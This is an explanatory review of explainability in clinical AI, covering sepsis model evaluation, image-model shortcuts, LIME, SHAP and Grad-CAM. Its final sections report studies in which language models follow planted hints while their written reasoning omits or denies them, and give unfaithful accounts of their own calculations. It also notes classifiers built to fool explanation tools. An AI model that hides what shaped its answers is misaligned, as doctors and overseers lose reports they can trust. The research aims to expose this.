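Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported that Epic switched to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis, for version 2 of its sepsis model. The new model relies far less on clinicians' suspicions. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems and repeated the test using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. However, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

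The target still depends on what clinicians do. Researchers who apply the consensus definition to hospital records count a patient as a case only if someone has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody treats a patient's sepsis, he isn't counted as a case, so the model's failure to flag him isn't counted as an error. An alert can also prompt the orders that make a patient count as a case, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility and found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 was introduced, so the effect was probably small.

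Another problem is the timing of the event that sepsis models are trained to predict. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met the consensus definition of sepsis. At the four health systems, the typical warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before that point, so some warnings that count as early would come after clinicians might already have wanted to treat. Clinicians may, however, suspect sepsis sooner when reading a written case than they would on a busy ward.

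The same model can get different results on the same patients depending on how its predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently during 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first gave each stay a single score, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

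That method overstates the model's accuracy because it ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis set off earlier in their stay, and because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, which leaves less time for false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues then checked, for each hour's score, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as a hospital might do to spare its staff, the AUROC was 0.53.

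The Boston hospitals used the general model, without tuning it to their own patients. With tuned versions and a 12-hour window, Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions. A hospital therefore can't tell from a headline AUROC of 0.86 how its nurses will experience the alerts.

### Ink and wires in medical images

Image models can also learn from signs that a doctor was suspicious. Clinicians often place a ruler beside a skin lesion that worries them, so a ruler in the photograph predicts cancer whatever the lesion looks like. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) cites a classifier that beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists even though its developers had erased the lesions from its training images.

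Attia and Mukherjee trained a melanoma classifier on images in which they had kept the lesion and repainted the skin around it. It made just over a quarter as many errors caused by background changes as a conventionally trained classifier, but was about as accurate on ordinary test images. The ordinary test therefore gave little sign of how much the conventionally trained classifier depended on the background.

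Large multimodal models, which take images and text and reply in text, have similar weaknesses. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined OpenFlamingo, a family of open models. They used a second model to rate how well each of about 20,000 words fitted each image. For every word, they found a matching direction in OpenFlamingo's internal values, then calculated whether a small shift in that direction would make the answer "malignant" more likely.

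Two of the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a kind of bleeding under the skin. The images that best matched these concepts showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. To confirm that the model was treating ink as a sign of cancer, the researchers added coloured dots to computer-generated pictures of skin, and the predicted probability of cancer rose. This happened on dark skin whether or not the prompt included example images with answers, but on light skin only when it didn't. A hospital that checked for this shortcut with one prompt could therefore miss that it appears with another.

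OpenFlamingo also gave lower probabilities of cancer when the background was a face or scalp. This is less clearly a mistake, since the site of a lesion can be informative, but it could lead to missed cancers. When Janizek and colleagues asked whether chest X-rays were normal, one of the most influential concepts was "wiring", which matched images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These wires suggest a doctor already thought the patient was ill. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the ink, because it rests on which images matched the concept.

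The models in this study had three or four billion parameters and came from a family released in 2023, so the findings may not apply to the much larger models behind current copilots. Researchers had earlier found a similar change in accuracy between light and dark skin when they added examples to GPT-4o's prompt, but they could not inspect the model's internal values to see whether ink marks were the reason.

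### Reading a model and testing its outputs

Janizek and colleagues also compared an audit of a model's internals with one that used only its outputs. They trained OpenFlamingo on pictures of simple shapes in which a feature, such as a colour, usually meant that the answer was "no". In the pictures for the audit, the same feature usually went with "yes". The output-only audit, which looked for correlations between features and outputs, identified the direction of that feature's effect correctly only 18% of the time, compared with 92% for the audit that used internal values. The output-only audit went wrong because the feature now appeared alongside another one that made the model answer "yes". A hospital could make the same mistake if its images contain coincidences that the training images did not.

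Reading a model's internals has weaknesses too. The method failed on features about position, such as whether a shape was at the top or bottom of the picture. Its labels could also be misleading, such as "purpura" for ink. The researchers therefore treated each finding as a hypothesis and edited images to test it. Anyone who can submit a picture to a commercial copilot can run a similar test by photographing a harmless mole with and without a pen mark, but they would first have to suspect that ink matters.

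Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model, and the asthma rule supports her claim. A test on another hospital's records would probably not have exposed the rule's error, because that hospital would also have rushed its asthma patients to intensive care. Testing the rule directly would have meant sending such patients home to see how many died. With the care-management algorithm, by contrast, the decisive evidence was already in the patients' health records, and the researchers only had to compare it with the scores.

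## Explaining a prediction after it is made: heat maps and feature scores

When people cannot follow how a model reaches its predictions, a hospital can add separate software that explains each prediction after the model makes it. Researchers call these post-hoc explanations. The four kinds clinicians see most often are LIME and SHAP, which score each of the patient's measurements; Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that raised the model's output; and retrieval software, which displays similar past cases. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed. A doctor cannot judge faithfulness just by looking at the explanation, because an unfaithful one can still make medical sense.

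### LIME: a simple model around one patient

A small enough piece of a curve is almost straight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which applies this idea to complicated models. LIME works with any model because it only has to submit inputs and collect outputs.

Suppose a model puts a man's risk of sepsis at 60%. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of his record, some with a normal pulse, some with a normal temperature. It runs the model on each copy and gives more weight to the copies most like the real record. Then it fits a weighted sum of perhaps five or ten of his measurements to the model's predictions. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis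 and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

In symbols, the software looks for the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, and πₓ weights each altered copy by its closeness to patient x. L is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs of f and g on the altered copies, weighted by πₓ. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of measurements in the sum. The resulting g approximates f near patient x and is short enough to read. For images, the software greys out patches instead of changing measurements.

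To test whether LIME's explanations are faithful to the model, Ribeiro and colleagues used simple text classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any one case, so they knew which words LIME should find. It found more than 90% of them. The complex models that people want LIME to explain can't be checked this way, because the right answer isn't known. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that LIME may misrepresent a model whose boundary between high and low risk is strongly curved.

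The altered copies are also random, so two runs can give the same patient different scores, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how grouping numerical inputs into bins affects the scores. In several settings, binning changed LIME's scores no more than a second run on identical data did. The top-ranked features stayed the same throughout, so these changes matter less to a doctor who reads only the top three features than to one who reads the whole list.

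### SHAP: dividing the credit

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the patient's features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for him and its average output. Imagine revealing his features to the model one at a time and noting how much each one changes the output. The change depends on which features came before, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The score of feature i is

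φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out feature i. The term f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

A small example shows how this works and what it hides. Suppose a sepsis model uses two signs, low blood pressure and high lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. It gives these risks:

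| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal blood pressure** | 10% | 20% |
| **Low blood pressure** | 20% | 60% |

The man has both signs. The starting point is a patient with neither, whose predicted risk is 10%. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk by 10 points to 20%, and low blood pressure then adds 40. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 points and lactate then adds 40. Each sign averages (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points, and 10 + 25 + 25 gives the model's prediction of 60%.

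Another model might give a risk of 10% with neither sign, 35% with either one alone and 60% with both. Each sign adds 25 points whether or not the other is present, so the man's SHAP scores are again 25 and 25. His doctor would see the same chart for both models, although they combine the signs differently. In the original model, each sign alone adds only 10 points, and the other 30 appear only when the two occur together. If his blood pressure returned to normal, the original model would put his risk at 20%, while the additive model would put it at 35%.

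This limitation follows from Lundberg and Lee's definition. They describe LIME, SHAP and several related methods as explanations of the form φ₀ + Σφᵢ, a starting value plus one number per feature, with no term for combinations of features. Extensions of SHAP can score pairs of features and would show the 30 points, but the usual chart has one bar per feature.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature scores with three properties. The scores add up exactly to the model's output. A missing feature gets a score of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

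Calculating the scores exactly is often infeasible, however. For eCARTv5's 97 inputs, applying the formula directly would take about 8 × 10²⁸ comparisons per score, so software uses shortcuts. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, but vital signs are correlated. The scores also depend on the starting point, which SHAP software usually sets to the average of a reference group. The same patient can therefore get different scores when compared with healthy adults rather than with other ward patients.

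Clinicians' opinions of these displays vary. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three cases each and rated a SHAP summary chart 4.5 out of 5 and LIME 3.1. One comment was that LIME is "too technical for routine clinical use". But the summary chart shows which features matter across all patients, so it does not explain any one patient's score. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians preferred clinician-friendly formats to raw SHAP plots.

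Barbu's team also let five people with healthcare backgrounds get SHAP scores through both a chat assistant and a dashboard. The language model behind the assistant chose which calculation to run but never received the results, so it could not misreport them. The participants found strengths in both tools, and the three interviewed wanted them combined. These ratings measure whether people like an explanation, and one that misrepresents how the prediction was made could be rated just as highly.

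### Grad-CAM: colouring the image

For X-rays, scans and photographs of skin, the usual explanation is a heat map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes one using the last scanning layer of a convolutional network, a type of neural network that scans an image for patterns. That layer produces several coarse grids, each showing where in the image one learned pattern appears.

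If y is the network's score for "malignant" and Aₖ is grid number k, the software first works out how much y would rise if each cell of the grid rose slightly. It averages this over the grid's Z cells to get a weight for the whole grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢⱼ

It then adds up the grids with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Finally, it stretches the result over the original image and colours it. The map is blurry because the grids in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe were only 14 cells by 14. It also shows where something mattered but not what it was. If a dermatologist has marked a mole with ink, a red patch over it could mean that the model had learned to recognise either melanoma or ink.

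### Similar past cases

A network turns an image into a long list of numbers before making a prediction. Retrieval software stores these lists for past patients whose diagnoses are known, finds those closest to the new patient's list, and displays those cases. If the image shows a mole and biopsies confirmed melanoma in four of the five closest matches, the doctor has evidence she can examine for herself.

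She cannot see which property made the network treat the images as alike. It might be that all five photographs contain a ruler. Some products could also use one network to make the prediction and another to find the neighbours, and then she could learn nothing from the neighbours about how the prediction was made.

### Testing heat maps

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines that method with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Maps from Grad-CAM alone did change, so it passed the test.

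The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. A radiologist could easily mistake such a map for evidence, because it would follow the anatomy.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticised the test, finding that its results depend on the task and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. But some methods still produce maps that barely change when the network is randomised. In tests for *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), after randomisation had left the network unable to classify anything, the correlation with the original maps was 1.000 for the Eigen-CAM method and 0.920 for LayerCAM.

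A map can depend on the weights, and so pass this test, but still mark the wrong places. A more direct check is to remove the regions that the map highlights and measure how far the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* with a network that classifies breast MRI scans. Their score was the network's average confidence as they removed more and more of the scan, so a lower score means a more faithful map. When they painted the regions black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for removing regions in random order. When they instead excluded the same regions from the network's calculation, the gap was much wider, at 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for random order.

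Both tests used the same maps. Black patches don't resemble anything in a real scan, so they probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. Poolpol and colleagues consider exclusion the better test, but the ranking of methods still changed with other choices. Their network was right about only 57% of scans, and the rankings might differ with a more accurate network.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM heat maps with a radiologist's outline of the tumour in 1,345 mammogram views with known cancers. The map's peak fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts but only 44% of views of dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. About half of this gap arose because the two groups had different kinds of cancer and image. Dense breasts more often had clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located less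 well than solid lumps.

A map that misses the cancer may still show correctly what the model used. Jaheen also filled in the cancers with surrounding tissue and found that the networks depended less on the cancers in dense breasts. In some of those cases, the map may have pointed elsewhere because the network was using something else. A map can also highlight the cancer while the network relies on other tissue. Agreement with the radiologist therefore measures whether the map looks right, not whether it faithfully shows what the network used.

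### Why the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For example, two explanations might have different top features, or a feature might count for the outcome in one and against it in the other. When the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the data scientists either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

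Two methods can conflict in this way and still both summarise the model accurately. Suppose LIME copies the record of the man with high lactate and low blood pressure, removing one sign or both. If all copies have equal weight, the best-fitting sum gives each sign 25 points, as SHAP does. If the weights strongly favour the copies closest to his record, the copy with neither sign hardly counts, and each sign gets nearly 40 points, because removing either one lowers his risk from 60% to 20%. Which result the doctor sees depends on how LIME weights the copies, a setting she probably doesn't know exists.

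Retraining is another source of disagreement. Many medical inputs nearly duplicate each other. Creatinine and urea, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on creatinine, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on urea. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that in such cases no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete. A faithful ranking has to put creatinine first for one model and urea first for the other, but a stable ranking has to give both models the same order. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to leave the two features tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

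The researchers checked the proof by computer and surveyed 77 public datasets, finding unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP scores and reporting ties where the order is unclear. This gives a hospital a more stable estimate of what the data support, but the averaged scores no longer describe the one model running on the ward.

### What a feature score leaves open

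A doctor who sees a high score for a measurement may conclude that raising the measurement would raise the risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their result covers SHAP and other methods with two properties. The scores add up to the model's output, and when the features do not interact, each feature gets the score it would get alone. The result applies to any reasonably flexible type of model, including ordinary neural networks.

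A model that predicts the risk of death from body temperature alone shows why. It might predict 30% at 35 °C, 5% at 37 °C and an average of 10% across all patients. A patient at 35 °C then gets a score of +20 points for temperature, even though raising his temperature to 37 °C would lower the prediction. A patient whose temperature puts him at the average risk of 10% gets a score of zero, although a slight change in temperature could raise or lower his prediction.

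Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. With the two-sign sepsis model, the doctor could enter a normal blood pressure and see the result change to 20%, which would show her what the SHAP chart hid.

Even a correct explanation of this kind describes the model rather than the patient. For the pneumonia models, it would have given asthma a negative score, which a doctor could have misread as evidence that asthma protects people.

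A model may even rely on features that have no connection with the illness, known as suppressor variables, which Afroogh and colleagues discuss. Suppose one of a hospital's two blood analysers reads slightly high. The machine used has nothing to do with how ill the patient is, but the model can use it to correct the reading, so "analyser" may appear among the reasons for the patient's score.

In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) trained a model on 1,014 records of pregnant women, to which they added a synthetic score for healthcare access based on regional figures from Bangladesh. SHAP ranked this score first. The ranking shows that the model used the score, but it is not evidence that better access would have changed any woman's risk.

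The scores also don't show whether a prediction is right. SHAP scores add up to 60% by design, whether or not the man has sepsis. If his lactate is high because of a recent seizure, or because someone mislabelled the sample, the chart will look the same. The chart can still help a doctor who knows about the seizure, since she can see that the model counted the lactate as a sign of infection.

People can also deliberately exploit the weaknesses of these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or sex but looked innocuous in both kinds of explanation. *SHLIME* (2025) later presented a defence, but an explanation is still weak evidence of fairness for a hospital or regulator when it comes from a seller with something to hide.

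### Tools for developers or for doctors

Defenders of these methods can point to faults the methods have exposed. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue for the classifier rose from 12 to 25.

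In another test, a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was 94% accurate on messages it had not been trained on but only 57% accurate on websites about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. People with no training in machine learning then improved the classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant. A similar check might have drawn attention to the role of antibiotics in version 1 of Epic's sepsis model.

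These faults were easy to recognise once somebody saw them, and the graduate students knew about misleading correlations from their courses. Developers can also look at hundreds of explanations, form a suspicion and test it by retraining the model without the suspect feature. If an explanation misleads them, they waste an experiment. A doctor has only a few minutes with one patient's chart, and a misleading explanation may affect the treatment.

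Afroogh and colleagues accept that the methods help with debugging but argue that the field should stop offering them to doctors and other users as a way to build trust. Their central argument is that a complete explanation would be as hard to follow as the model, while a simple one must leave out or distort part of the calculation. They add that explanations tend to be least accurate for borderline cases, where doctors would most want them.

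Instead of such explanations, they propose that experts test and certify a model's predictions, and that specialists continue to study its internal workings. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades based on clinical trials, although nobody fully understands how it works.

The dilemma is a convincing objection to any chart that claims to give the reasons for a prediction. It is a weaker objection to answering narrow questions, because an answer about one change to one patient's record can be both simple and exact. For example, "With normal blood pressure, the model would put his risk at 20%" accurately describes part of the two-sign model. Certification would also leave a gap, because the doctor would know how often the model is right but not whether it is right about the patient in front of her.

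## The reasons that language-model copilots write for their advice

A copilot built on a language model can write reasons for its advice in ordinary sentences. AMIE, a research system from Google, talks to patients and plans their care over several visits. Zohny's *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* describes how AMIE writes a step-by-step analysis of each case and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. A doctor can dispute such reasons in a way that she cannot dispute a heat map. But the reasons may not describe how the model arrived at the advice.

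### What a copilot shows and what a doctor can check

Some copilots give a rationale of a few sentences for their advice. If the model writes the advice first, the rationale cannot have influenced it, because the model generates text in order. A doctor can still compare the rationale with the patient's record and with what she knows about the illness.

Many models instead write intermediate steps before the answer, known as a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the steps can change the answer, and they often improve it. Zohny puts the rate of invented statements in AMIE's setting at 0.7% for models that reason this way and more than 5% for versions that don't. A doctor can check each step, for example whether a dose follows from the patient's kidney function. But she may not be reading the original steps. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When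 Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that products often hide the chain of thought, show a smaller model's summary of it, or display only a label such as "analysing".

Citations usually depend on retrieval. Software searches a collection of guidelines or papers and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer with markers that point to those passages. A model without retrieval can also produce references, but it generates them like any other text, and some do not exist. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists three questions to ask about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision it informs.

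A stated confidence, such as 85 out of 100, is the hardest to check because nothing in a single case can confirm it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, an exam question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model chose an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, with a confidence of 85. They then had the question reworded three times, and one version led the model to a different genetic disorder. That version, as quoted in the paper, mentions only "distinct facial features", so it may have lost some detail. Even so, a reader could not have told from the 85 that rewording the question might change the diagnosis.

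### A sound argument may not be a faithful one

Suppose the 68-year-old man on the ward has a fever and a fast pulse, and a colleague has written "probably a urine infection" in his notes. The copilot recommends antibiotics for a urine infection, and its rationale cites the fever, the pulse and white cells in his urine.

His doctor can check whether this argument is medically sound without knowing anything about the network. She can look up the urine result, judge whether a urine infection explains his rapid breathing, and consider pneumonia. If the argument is sound, she can act on it even if the model reached its advice in some other way.

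The argument can be sound without being faithful to how the copilot reached its answer. Without the colleague's note, the copilot might have suggested pneumonia. The rationale could read exactly the same whether or not the note influenced the answer, so the doctor couldn't detect that influence even by reading carefully. If the note did decide the answer, she would be counting the copilot as a second opinion when it had only repeated her colleague's guess. To find out, she could delete the note and run the copilot again, preferably several times, since its answers can vary at random.

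A model's explanation can be sound without being faithful, even for a simple sum. The Anthropic researchers who traced the pre-eclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also looked at how it added 36 and 59. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the network combined a rough estimate, something near 36 plus something near 60, with other features for calculating the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct and anyone can check it, but the explanation left out the rough estimate that the network had used.

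According to Barez and colleagues, a chain of thought is faithful only if its steps affect the answer and include every critical cause of it. They also look for sound reasoning, but less strictly, because a faithful account of a bad inference will itself be unsound.

Medical evaluations have mostly measured whether a model's rationale is sound. For *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, experts identified the steps needed to reach the right answer and counted how many appeared in the rationale. But a rationale could contain every step and still have played no part in producing the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies this gap in existing scoring schemes.

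In medical triage, for example, a model's rationale might leave out the influence of the patient's gender. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) compared the advice that leading models gave young men and women with identical neurological symptoms. For the women, the models favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that is more common in young women, and rated the case as less urgent. For the men, they tended to give a less specific diagnosis of raised pressure and a referral to the emergency department.

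A doctor who read the advice for one of these women could find the medical flaw, because such symptoms need urgent assessment whatever the cause. But unless the rationale mentioned the patient's sex, the doctor would have to enter the same case with a male patient to discover that sex had changed the advice.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

In the best-known faithfulness tests, researchers generally give the model a question with something added that should not decide the answer, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the addition.

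Barez and colleagues summarise the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions whose correct option always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues inserted an answer into the prompt as a hint and tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models used a hint while denying that there was one.

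Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran tests of this kind on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one, they added a line stating that a particular option was correct when it was not:

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost none |
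| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost none |

Claude's explanations were more open about the hint than the other models' were, but Claude followed it about as often. The team also repeated a version of the 2023 test, with three worked examples whose correct answer was always B. This time the pattern had almost no effect, and the models chose B in only 1% or 2% of the cases where it was wrong.

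Newer models have replaced all three, and the hint was cruder than anything in a real patient's record. A model trained to follow instructions may also treat "the correct answer is B" almost as an order. The researchers used software to search the explanations for mentions of the hint, and it could have missed subtle ones. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's more general warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. An explanation that omits the hint also isn't necessarily false. But the omission is what matters to the doctor with her colleague's note, because she wants to know whether the copilot's opinion is independent.

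### Deleting the stated reasons

Another kind of test removes the reasons a model gives and checks whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a passage copied from the question. They then blanked out one passage at a time in the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on six models, most of them small or specialised, using 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and they then removed each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. In the newborn case, removing mention of the heart defect changed the answer, but removing mention of the jaw and palate did not.

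Both teams take such results as evidence that much of the stated reasoning came after the fact. The test is too strict to establish that on its own, as the NEWS2 chart shows. The man on the ward scored 7, with no more than 2 points from any single observation. If a nurse blanked out any one observation, he would still score at least 5, enough for an urgent response. By this test, none of the observations would count as a reason for that response, even though the chart records exactly how he got his score.

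Redundant evidence of this kind could also explain why removing a concept changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of incorrect ones, which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Textbook cases usually contain several signs of the same illness, so a model that used all of them would keep its answer when one was removed. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The deletions also sometimes removed conclusions rather than findings about the patient. In the newborn case, two of the three concepts that passed the test were conclusions, namely DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid hormone.

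Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. The two rates come from groups of very different sizes, since ChatGPT-5 initially got only eight of the 100 questions wrong. Every model's overall accuracy fell slightly.

Researchers can also change the written reasoning while keeping the question the same. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a copilot's reasoning will be as faithful on diagnosis as it is on drug doses.

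The hint tests are the stronger evidence because they identify a specific influence and show that the explanation omits it. Medical developers have often assumed that explanations are faithful anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and in 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the chain reflecting the model's actual reasoning. Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

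### How well citations support the claims

A citation can be useful even if it did not influence the advice, as long as the source supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often sources support the claims that models cite them for. The researchers gave 14 models 222 computer-written questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked the quotations against the guidelines, and a language model that the researchers had validated against human judgement decided whether the quotations fully supported the claims.

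The results for five of the models, as percentages of each model's claims, were:

| Model | Had an accurate quotation | Fully supported by it | Supportable from the sections provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

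The last column includes claims for which the researchers could find a better quotation in the text given to the model. For Claude Opus 5, most of the shortfall therefore came from quotations that covered only part of a claim, such as the drug but not the dose. A doctor could often find the rest by opening the guideline, but the quotations were supposed to save her that work. The two small models at the bottom of the table often produced no accurate quotation.

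Earlier evaluations had worse results partly because support was measured differently. Zhang and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of the web sources that language models give for medical answers, in which half or more of the responses were not fully supported. By that measure, a response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer, so if its unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about half of its answers would be fully supported. Zhang and colleagues also cite VERICITE, a 2026 evaluation that used a different kind of model to check individual sentences and found that sources supported only a minority of the cited claims.

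Physicians still have to check a copilot's advice when its citations are accurate. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter, divides this into checking the source, checking how the model interpreted it, and checking that the conclusion follows and suits the patient, which is the slowest step. For a patient with both heart failure and kidney disease, a copilot might correctly cite one trial on each condition, even though each trial excluded people with the other. Ashoo asks how much work the copilot saves if the physician has to rebuild the whole argument to check it.

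Software can do some of the checking. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits an answer into individual facts and links each one to a source passage. This makes claims easier to look up, but someone still has to decide whether the facts together justify the treatment.

### Why fluent reasoning can make a reader defer

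Physicians interviewed in the United States and the Netherlands for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking a model's answers by comparing them with their own knowledge and gut feeling, asking the model further questions, and looking at its references. The references gave them a sense of security. Further questions are a weaker check than they seem, because the replies come from the same model and can be just as persuasive when the original answer was wrong.

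Lack and colleagues offer an account of how written reasoning leads people to defer to a system, giving its judgement more weight than their own. A chain of thought resembles a person working through a problem, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence". Readers start to regard the software as something that thinks and so could take over a judgement. People do not defer to everyone who can think, so readers must also believe that the system knows better than they do. Its reputation for machine precision and for outperforming doctors encourages that belief. Readers may then extend it too far, for instance by assuming that a model that is good at finding pneumonia on scans is good at diagnosis in general.

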